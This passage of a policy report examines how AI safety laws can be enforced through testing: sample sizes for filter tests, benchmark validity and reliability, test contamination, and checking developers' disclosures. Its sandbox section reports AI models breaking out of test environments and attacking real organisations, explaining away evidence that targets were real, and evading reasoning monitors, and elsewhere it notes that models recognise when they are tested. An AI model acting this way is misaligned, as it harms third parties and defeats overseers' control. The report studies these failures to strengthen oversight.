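All of these figures assume that attempts are independent, but in real tests they often aren't. Writing new prompts takes more work than repeating old ones, so an evaluator might write 30 prompts and send each ten times. The evaluator would then report 300 attempts, which would seem to be enough for the 1% rule.

But if a filter catches a prompt once, it will probably catch it again, so later repeats add little information. Statisticians measure this with the correlation between attempts that use the same prompt, which is 0 if repeats are independent and 1 if they always agree. With *k* repeats per prompt and a correlation of *r*, the effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 300 attempts are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. By the 3/*n*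 shortcut, a test with no failures then supports only a claim that the failure rate is below about 5.5%.

More repeats would not fix the test. With 30 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, even a million repeats of each prompt would provide no more information than 60 independent attempts. To match 299 independent attempts at ten repeats each, the evaluator would need about 165 different prompts. Prompts can also resemble one another even when their wording differs, so 300 requests built from one template test only that template.

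If no prompt gets through, the evaluator can't tell whether failures would have come in clusters, and has to estimate the correlation from a pilot study or a similar system. The safest default is to count each prompt once.

Repeats are still useful because a model's answers can vary between attempts, and the Network warns that this can happen even at the setting meant to remove randomness. In a separate report on benchmark statistics, NIST recommends a method that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model, which lets an analyst separate variation between questions from variation between repeats. NIST tried the method on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. However, those benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning. Safeguard failures are much rarer than wrong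 answers, so the method would have fewer failures from which to make its estimates.

### Attackers who adapt

A failure rate describes a safeguard's performance against a particular population of requests. Attackers search for requests that work, then reuse and share them, rather than drawing from that population at random. A safeguard could block 99.9% of an evaluator's requests and still fail every time against one phrasing the evaluator did not think of.

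An unskilled attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. If a safeguard fails 0.5% of the time, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A 1% limit on the failure rate is therefore weak protection where one success could be catastrophic, unless the developer also notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

So testers should report the percentage with its conditions, such as "under 1% against this set of attacks, on this version, on this date." This figure is useful for catching a careless developer and for checking that an update has not weakened a filter. For determined attackers, it is better to measure how long a skilled team takes to find a method that works reliably, and how quickly the developer detects and blocks it. A rule could require both measures and fix the number of expert hours beforehand. Neither result is a guarantee,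 however large the sample, because the next attacker may know a technique that did not exist at the time of the test.

### Equipment and cost

Evaluators can use existing software for some of the work. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, send prompts to models, handle errors and log the results. Both come with many public question sets. The Network recommends such shared tools partly because home-made code introduces mistakes and makes a test harder for others to repeat.

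Public test questions may have leaked into a model's training data, so a good score could reflect memorisation. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on hidden data, starting with systems that process images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Evaluators must also identify exactly what they tested, and a model's public name isn't enough. Different hosting companies may run the same model with a shorter context window or with its numbers rounded to save computing power, and either can make it less capable. For a legal test, the developer should preserve the version under test so that a second evaluator can test it too. The evaluator should keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and record the host, the settings and the version of the test code. If another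 model did the scoring, the evaluator should also keep that model's logs and a check of its scores against human judgement. With only an average score, a court could not tell whether the model solved the tasks or found the answers in the test environment, which is a known problem.

Computing for a frontier agent test can be expensive. ARC Prize published the cost of testing GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning settings on each of its two harnesses. The 12 configurations cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, and about $359,000 in total. Good elicitation cost less in this case. At the highest reasoning setting, the adapted harness scored 98.6% for $17,332, while the standard one scored 62.7% for $26,098. A filter test with short requests should need far less computing, and most of its cost will be paying people to write the attacks.

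ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public for its human baseline and paid each $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. At that rate, one session for each of the 276 volunteers in the trial described earlier would cost about $32,000, excluding the per-game payments. A realistic laboratory trial would take much longer than 90 minutes and need supervisors and laboratory space.

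Budgets like these force choices about what to test. The Network admits it is still an open question which of its recommended practices an evaluator short of money should put first. In a legal test, the evaluator should not economise on logs or on preserving the model version, because nobody can recreate them later. The evaluator can run more attempts later if the plan allowed for them.

### When the test itself causes harm

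To measure a model's dangerous abilities, evaluators often remove its safeguards and encourage it to use those abilities fully. They therefore need a *sandbox*, an environment from which the model cannot reach outside systems. Several sandboxes failed in 2026.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and its fuller account in September traced all four to exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a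 real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In its written reasoning, the model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by explaining away evidence that the systems were real and pursuing the task recklessly. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model barely changed its behaviour and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Written instructions therefore cannot replace closing the connection. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

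Similar incidents have happened elsewhere. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions. So a correctly configured test can still be unsafe if the plan lets a model without safeguards reach real systems.

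Detection was also slow. The fourth incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and missed a set of relevant ones. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. Evaluators should monitor network traffic and the model's actions as well as the model's own account of them.

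Before an exercise begins, someone other than its builder should confirm from inside the environment that outside systems are unreachable. The instructions should state which systems the model may attack. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four cases did this. A person or program needs to be able to stop the exercise while it is running. If the connection was open, the evaluator should report an incident and discard the score, because the model was not taking the planned test.

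Anthropic now has requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A regulator that orders dangerous-capability tests will need its own requirements, including rules on who must warn and compensate bystanders if a test's effects spread beyond the test environment.

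## Showing that a test measures what the rule is about

An evaluator can plan a test well, run enough attempts and seal the sandbox, and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a filter blocks all 299 requests for help with biological weapons, but the evaluator wrote every request in blunt language that no real attacker would use. The result is precise, but it has little bearing on the developer's promise, which concerns people who would disguise their requests.

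*Validity* is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion someone draws from it. *Reliability* is the degree to which the result stays the same when the test is repeated or another evaluator runs it. A multiple-choice biology exam is reliable if a model gets almost the same score every time, but that score is poor evidence that an untrained person could do laboratory work with the model's help. The same exam might be a valid test of what the model knows, because validity depends on the conclusion as well as the questions.

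A test can also be unreliable even when it covers the right subject. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use software tools. The score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, although the 95 tasks and the configuration were the same each time. The model approached the tasks differently on each run, and the second model that graded it wrote new marking criteria each time. The average of 69.4% is fairly steady, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. But if a rule set a pass mark of 70% and the developer ran the test once, the model would have roughly even odds of passing.

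To validate a test, an evaluator checks whether its content matches the harm named in the rule, whether the score predicts what happens in use, whether repeated runs and different evaluators give the same result, and whether that result holds under small changes in wording or tools. The evaluator makes these checks in this order because repeating a test of the wrong thing is pointless. According to the International Network's guidance, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, already requires evaluations to have internal validity (the score has the cause the evaluator thinks it has), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

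### Matching the content to the harm

The first check depends more on subject experts than on statisticians. The experts break the harm down into the steps a person would have to carry out, then mark which steps the test covers. For example, making a biological weapon takes manual skill as well as knowledge, and a question set covers only the knowledge. The question set can still be useful, but the evaluator should list what it leaves out so that nobody mistakes a low score for evidence about the whole harm.

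Researchers call this *construct validity*, because what they want to measure ("reasoning", "harmlessness") is an abstract construct that they can observe only through some task. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well published language model benchmarks address construct validity. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences for keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

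Most of these articles (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

The choice of questions was often a problem too. About 27% of the tests relied at least partly on whatever material was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers.

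The review has limits. One main reviewer coded each article, and when a second reviewer independently coded a sample of 46, their agreement was only moderate (0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out tests that companies run privately, which make up much of the evidence on frontier models. Those tests could be better or worse than the published ones, and outsiders cannot tell which.

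Two sound tests of the same thing should rank models in roughly the same order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Safety benchmarks that shared a label often agreed only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks with the same subject.

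BBQ-accuracy, a widely used test of social bias, produced model rankings closer to those of the reasoning tests than to those of the other bias tests. A developer could therefore improve a model's "bias" score by making the model better at reasoning, without making it fairer. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias test companies report for new commercial models.

Two benchmarks may reasonably define bias in different ways, so weak agreement between them does not prove that either is invalid. It is still a problem for enforcement, because a developer whose safety framework promises only to "test for bias" can choose among tests that identify different models as biased. The framework should state which definition of bias it uses, and the auditor should ask why the chosen test fits that definition.

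### Comparing the score with what happens in use

Models now answer difficult biology questions very well, sometimes better than experts. This does not show that they can help an untrained person in a laboratory, which researchers have rarely tested directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this.

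The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

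The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so there was no sign the models helped. But with so few successes, nine in total, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Other measures looked better for the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the work. The researchers then pooled the tasks and estimated that the models raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished,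 so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

The trial is evidence that models from mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do this work, and that an effect much larger than 2.6-fold on a typical task is unlikely. It also shows why question sets are a weak substitute for watching people work, because participants often could not get accurate answers out of the models or recognise wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

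The trial does not rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A new trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The result also doesn't cover people with more training. Nor does it cover a complete project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials.

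The trial also doesn't cover newer models. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the trial's eight weeks were over, and the models it tested were already out of date when the results came out in February 2026. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using it to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. The trial would not support a developer's claim in late 2026 that its latest model is safe.

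Trials this slow cannot precede every release, but regulators could use an occasional one to calibrate cheaper tests. If novices did better with models that scored higher on a question set, regulators would have a reason to trust the question set between trials. One trial with one generation of models is only a starting point for that comparison.

Another weakness of tests of how a model tends to behave is that models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

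### When different evaluators run the same test

If a rule applies in several countries, a model should not pass in one and fail in another because two laboratories wrote their software differently. The national institutes have held three joint exercises since 2024 to find out how closely their results agree.

*A Pilot Testing Exercise* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. Singapore's first score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 89.9%, while the UK got 94.8% and the US 96.4%. Under a rule with a pass mark of 92%, the model would have failed in Singapore and passed in the other two countries.

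The institutes shared their code and logs and found the causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's reply in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

On a reading test called SQuAD2.0, the model scored 82.7 when the US team tested it, 77.5 when Singapore's did and 73.3 when the UK's did. The US team had told the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining detailed instructions, while the other two used basic ones. The gap came from this difference in elicitation rather than from a mistake, so debugging could not remove it. A rule therefore has to specify how much effort evaluators should put into elicitation.

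A second exercise covered conversations in several languages, and the third, which was much larger, covered AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In one half of the third exercise, two models acted as agents in nine languages, on tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people from the institutes judged the same records.

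According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, the two judge models disagreed with the human graders on average about 23% and 28% of the time. In most languages the judge models were too lenient. In one case, an agent was told to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judge models rated the task harmless. In other cases, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The human graders counted this as a failure, but some judge models counted it as a pass.

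Most large tests now use models as graders. If a grader misses a quarter of the unsafe behaviour, a model that behaves unsafely in 4% of cases will appear to do so in 3%. The evaluator can correct for this only after people have checked a sample.

People also disagreed. For example, the institutes had to discuss whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some annotators passed or failed every case, while others were more willing to mark a case as impossible to judge. Better graders can settle such cases only if someone first decides what counts as harm under the rule.

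Evaluators running the same benchmark sometimes use different questions. In *Every Eval Ever* (2026), researchers repeated 14 public benchmarks on three models and compared the results with the official records, answer by answer. They could not compare the results for one benchmark because, although they had followed the official recipe, a change in the order of rows in the data had caused the software to pick different examples.

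### Small changes in wording and tools

The last check is whether the result holds when the evaluator changes something that should not matter. This might be the phrasing of a question for a chatbot, but for an agent it is mostly the harness.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 runs on 22 agent benchmarks to find out how much of the difference between scores came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with its own harness. For rankings of the underlying models, it fell to between 0.15 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark.

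The usual response to an unreliable test is to add more tasks, and their formula shows why this often fails:

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *H*/*h* + *E*/(*t* × *h*))

*M* is the variance from lasting differences between models. *T* is the variance from some models doing better on some tasks, *H* is the same for harnesses, and *E* is the remaining variance. The test uses *t* tasks and *h* harnesses. As the number of tasks grows, *T*/*t* and *E*/(*t* × *h*) shrink towards zero, but *H*/*h* does not change. If *M* and *H* are equal, a test with one harness cannot exceed a reliability of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, however many tasks it has. With four harnesses, the maximum rises to 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. On the benchmarks in the study, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10.

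The number of harnesses an evaluator needs depends on what the rule covers. If it covers a product that people use in one fixed form, the evaluator can get a dependable ranking by testing with the product's own harness. If it covers the model itself, the evaluator needs several harnesses, because customers may connect the model to their own tools.

A rule with a pass mark also needs accurate scores, not just a dependable ranking. A test harness that adds ten points to every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged but may put every model above the pass mark.

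Other evidence on this is mixed. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one setting in the harness moved a model's score on a customer-service test by up to 27 percentage points. That was only four of the 15 tasks, and repeating the test unchanged could move the score by about two tasks. In the cybersecurity half of the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found that rewording the agent's instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. The tools overlapped, so the models could usually manage without one of them. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random, lowered the success rate of one model but not the other. Small changes often seem to be harmless, while switching to a different harness often seems to affect scores, but an evaluator has to try a change on a particular test to find out its effect.

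The joint exercise also found faults in the test environments. On one benchmark, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was named "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four failures in ten attempts. The models could have worked around most of these faults, so not every one changed the outcome. But in a test for dangerous abilities, any fault that stops a model from succeeding makes it look safer than it is. A regulator should therefore be at least as suspicious of unexplained failures as of unexplained successes.

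### How tests wear out

A test that passes all these checks may not pass them a year later. One reason is *contamination*, which happens when a model's training data include the test questions or answers. Another is *saturation*, which happens when models score so highly that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Grading faults also matter more as scores rise, because a growing share of the questions that models still get wrong are themselves faulty.

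SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, suffered from contamination and faulty grading. A model passes a problem if its fix satisfies automatic checks. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove bad problems from an earlier version, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

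OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected fixes that worked. Others tested for features that the problem did not ask for. Because the sample excluded problems that the model solved consistently, the rate for all 500 is probably lower. But the faulty problems already found, about 82, make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would have difficulty scoring much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

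OpenAI also looked for contamination in three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. Contamination raises scores and faulty checks lower them, and nobody can tell from a final score how much each has changed it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, now labels the test "flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch also made major changes to its harness for the test in February 2026, so its scores from before and after may not be comparable.

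FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A high score is still good evidence that a model can solve such problems, but the test can't show how much better the next model is.

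A frontier test can become obsolete in 14 months. New York City took about 19 months to get from enacting Local Law 144 to enforcing it, so a legislature that named a frontier test in a statute might find it obsolete before the first inspection. If the test's questions had leaked into a model's training data, the score would overstate the model's ability. This would cause a false alarm where a high score triggers the rule, or a false pass where a high score counts in the developer's favour. If new models all scored near the maximum, they would all cross the threshold, and the rule would no longer separate the more dangerous models from the rest.

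The statute should name the harm and the model ability that would contribute to it, and leave the choice of test to an agency that can change it quickly. Each approved test should have an expiry date. When the agency replaces a test, it should run the old and new ones on the same models for a while, because otherwise nobody will know whether a change in scores came from the models or the test. Keeping some questions secret slows contamination, but it also prevents developers and critics from spotting faulty ones. The agency could publish the secret questions when it retires them, so that outsiders can check them then.

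### The minimum validation record

Published results rarely include enough information to check whether a test measures what the rule is about. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 50,461 public results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was nothing to compare it with. Where both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported scores, the developers' entries included none of the basic details needed to reproduce the result, and the outside evaluators' entries included about 17% of them.

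A regulator that relies on a test should ask the evaluator for a short record with at least these entries:

1. The harm named in the rule, the exact conclusion the test should support, and the parts of the harm that the test does not cover.
2. How the evaluator chose the tasks, and which subject experts reviewed them.
3. Any evidence that the score predicts what happens outside the test, with the date and the models involved.
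4. The results of every run, how much they varied, and the result of at least one repeat by a different team.
5. Results with different wording and, for agents, with at least one other harness.
6. How often the automatic grader disagreed with people on a sample of answers.
7. Checks for contamination, faulty tasks and faults in the test environment, including a review of failed attempts.
8. The versions of the model and the test, all settings, and the date after which someone must validate the test again.

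Much of this draws on the checklist by Bean and colleagues and on the International Network's guidance, though neither presents it as a condition for legal use. The public version may need to leave some things out, but the regulator should still see the full record. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian proposal for evaluators to be open about their methods but withhold sensitive material, such as questions about weapons or details of successful attacks.

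For the filter in the earlier example, the first entry might be that the test covers written requests in English but not images or other languages. The third would probably be empty, because nobody knows how a failure rate on test requests relates to the number of real attackers who get through. The sixth takes little work to fill in and might change the result, since a grader that mistakes harmful answers for refusals would make a bad filter look good.

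One objection is that hardly any existing test could fill in every entry in the record well. Only about half of published benchmarks come with any argument for their validity, and the best trial of real-world biological help was too small to settle its main question. If regulators had to wait for fully valid tests, they could not enforce any rule that depends on testing, and developers could challenge every unwelcome result by pointing to a gap in the record.

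But an imperfect record can still be useful. An evaluator can write "unknown" in an entry, and the regulator can take that into account when deciding what to do. A worrying score on a poorly validated test is enough reason to order a better test, but not to take a model off the market. Some conclusions need very little validation. For example, a red-teamer who gets a prohibited request past a filter has disproved the claim that the filter blocks every such request, whatever else the test predicts.

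The objection is stronger against a finding that a model is safe, because that finding depends on every entry in the record. But if the rule were postponed, the developer would still put the model on sale based on the same tests, and people outside the company would be less likely to learn how weak those tests were.

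## Checking that required disclosures are complete and true

A well-validated test is of little use to outsiders if the developer misreports or omits the result. Most duties in the three state laws are to publish or report something, so enforcing them depends heavily on checking documents.

A checker has to find out whether the company published the document, whether it contains everything the law lists, and whether it is true. Anyone with a web browser can check whether the document was published, as Wright and colleagues' students did with New York's hiring audits. Checking whether it is complete takes a trained reader who can recognise, for example, that "we tested the model extensively" is not a summary of results. Checking whether it is true usually takes evidence from inside the company.

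Suppose a developer reports that four of the 2,000 disguised requests it sent to its filter got through. The web search would find the report on the website, and the trained reader would accept it because it includes a result. If the real number was 40, no one could tell from the report.

| Disclosure | To see if it is complete, compare it with | To see if it is true, compare it with |
|---|---|---|
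| Safety framework (SB 53) | The topics listed in the Act | Records of what the company did, such as sign-offs before release |
| Transparency report on a new model (SB 53) | The Act's list and the company's own framework | Test logs, and a repeat of the tests by another team |
| Training-data summary (EU AI Act) | The European Commission's template | The company's records of the data it used |
| Label on AI-generated content | The wording or hidden mark the law requires | The origin of the image, video or text |
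| Incident report | The details the law requires | System logs, and accounts from victims and employees |

Test logs are good evidence because the software writes them during the test, before anyone knows which results will be awkward. But auditors won't ask for the log of a test they don't know about, so an employee may be the only person who can reveal that the developer ran a test and didn't disclose it. Repeating a test is less conclusive than reading its log, because a difference in prompting alone can change the score. A result that doesn't match the developer's is a reason to ask for the logs, but it doesn't prove that the developer lied.

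### How much developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford University and other institutions score the disclosures of leading AI companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index ("foundation model" is another term for a general-purpose model). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers 13 companies and one flagship model from each, such as OpenAI's o3. Each company gets a score out of 100 for what it discloses about how it built the model, what the model can do and how people use it. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

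The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had changed some of the questions and added new companies. IBM scored 95. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that they shared nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or their efforts to reduce those risks. The five companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be very open.

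The index's main weakness is that it measures how complete companies' disclosures are, not whether they are true, so even a score of 95 does not show accuracy. A developer that invented a plausible account of its training data would score as well as one that told the truth, and better than one that declined to answer. The index's questions also go well beyond what any law requires, so a score of 14 does not show that a company broke the law.

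### Two alleged breaches of SB 53

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own safety framework. Both accusations rest on public documents, but outsiders can verify much more of one than of the other.

The first, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. At that level, the company's framework called for extra safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and the Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

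Anyone can read the framework and judge its wording, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found it unambiguous. But OpenAI's defence also depends on what the model can do, which is much harder to check from outside. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks unaided. This is a reason for doubt but doesn't settle the matter. Even an auditor with all of OpenAI's records might be able to confirm only that its experts had reached this judgement, not whether it was correct.

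In September, the Midas Project alleged at least three further breaches. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet its legal duties. In it, the company promised to assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's safety reports for a preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself and for GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers.

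OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. But the Midas Project points out that this framework does not cover loss of control, a striking gap given the escape OpenAI disclosed in July.

This allegation is easier to check because a reader only has to compare the framework with the three reports. But a reader can't tell from them whether OpenAI assigned the missing tiers internally and kept them private. An investigator could ask for the tiers and the dates staff recorded them. If those records exist, the dispute is about whether OpenAI had to publish them, and if they don't, OpenAI skipped a step it had promised to take. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

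A small non-profit could make both accusations because the problems were visible in OpenAI's own documents. If a developer published a tier for every model but chose the tiers dishonestly, a group like the Midas Project would probably find no evidence of it.

### Training-data summaries

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template asks for the main datasets, the amount of data in broad ranges and, for material the developer collected from the web, the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. A trained reader can compare a summary with the template without technical access.

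Outsiders can test whether a summary is true in two ways, but neither is conclusive. One is for website owners to check their server logs for visits from the developer's crawler, the software that collects pages. If a site the crawler visited heavily isn't on the list, the developer may have left it out improperly, but the site may also fall below the 10% cut-off, or the developer may have collected the pages without using them.

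The other method is to test what the model can recite, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. If a model reproduces long passages of a book, it has almost certainly trained on that text, though perhaps from a copy on another site. But a model may have trained on the book and still recite none of it, so to be sure, a regulator needs the developer's records of what it collected, filtered out and used. The AI Office can now demand these records.

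### Content labels and detector errors

Some laws require labels on AI-generated content. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a California law that requires certain generative AI companies to add digital watermarks, which are signals hidden in a file that software can detect. An outsider can easily test compliance by making images with the company's tool and checking them for the watermark. If 299 images all carry it, the outsider can be 95% confident, by the same calculation as for safeguards, that the tool omits it less than 1% of the time on requests of that kind.

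A platform that must label the AI images its users upload is harder to check, because a user may have removed the watermark or used a tool that never added one. The inspector then has to use a detector, software that guesses from the image itself whether AI made it.

Suppose a detector misses 10% of AI images and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. An inspector runs it on 10,000 images, of which 500 are AI-made. The detector correctly flags 450 AI images and wrongly flags 190 of the 9,500 real ones. If the platform had labelled nothing and the regulator fined it for every flagged image, 190 of the 640 fines, or about 30%, would be for real images.

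The share of false flags rises as platforms get better at labelling. Suppose the platform has already labelled 400 of the AI images correctly, and the inspector runs the detector on the 9,600 images without labels. The detector finds 90 of the 100 remaining AI images and still flags 190 real ones, so 68% of its flags are false. If the regulator penalised the platform for every flagged image, most of the penalties would be mistaken, even though the platform had labelled most of its AI images.

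Detectors are more useful for estimating how much AI content a platform carries. An analyst can correct for both kinds of error with this formula:

AI share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

In the first example, this gives (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.05, or 500 images, which is correct only because the error rates are correct. But the detector's maker may have measured those rates on quite different pictures. If the detector flags 4% of real images on this platform, the same 640 flags suggest only about 280 AI images.

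A regulator that wants to fine a platform should therefore start with images whose origin it knows. It can generate its own, upload them from ordinary accounts and count how many the platform labels. It can also use a detector to choose suspicious images, then ask the uploader for the original file or ask AI companies whether their tools made it. A single flag from the detector is reasonable grounds for asking these questions, but not for a penalty.

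The law also has to allow for the platform's own detector, which makes the same kinds of mistake. If the platform in the first example labelled everything its detector flagged, it would wrongly label 190 real photographs as AI-generated and still miss 50 AI images. No platform could comply with a duty to label every AI image correctly. A duty to preserve existing watermarks and label every image that has one is narrower, but an inspector could enforce it with a few hundred test uploads.

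### Incident reports

A checker may not know that an incident report is missing. A developer that files nothing may have had no incidents, or it may have hidden them, failed to notice them, or decided that none was serious enough to report.

The OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

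The state sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites unfair-competition and nuisance law on its first page, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. OpenAI also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. These are one side's allegations, but if the figure of 80 is right, someone who relied on reports filed under SB 53 may not have learned of any of those incidents.

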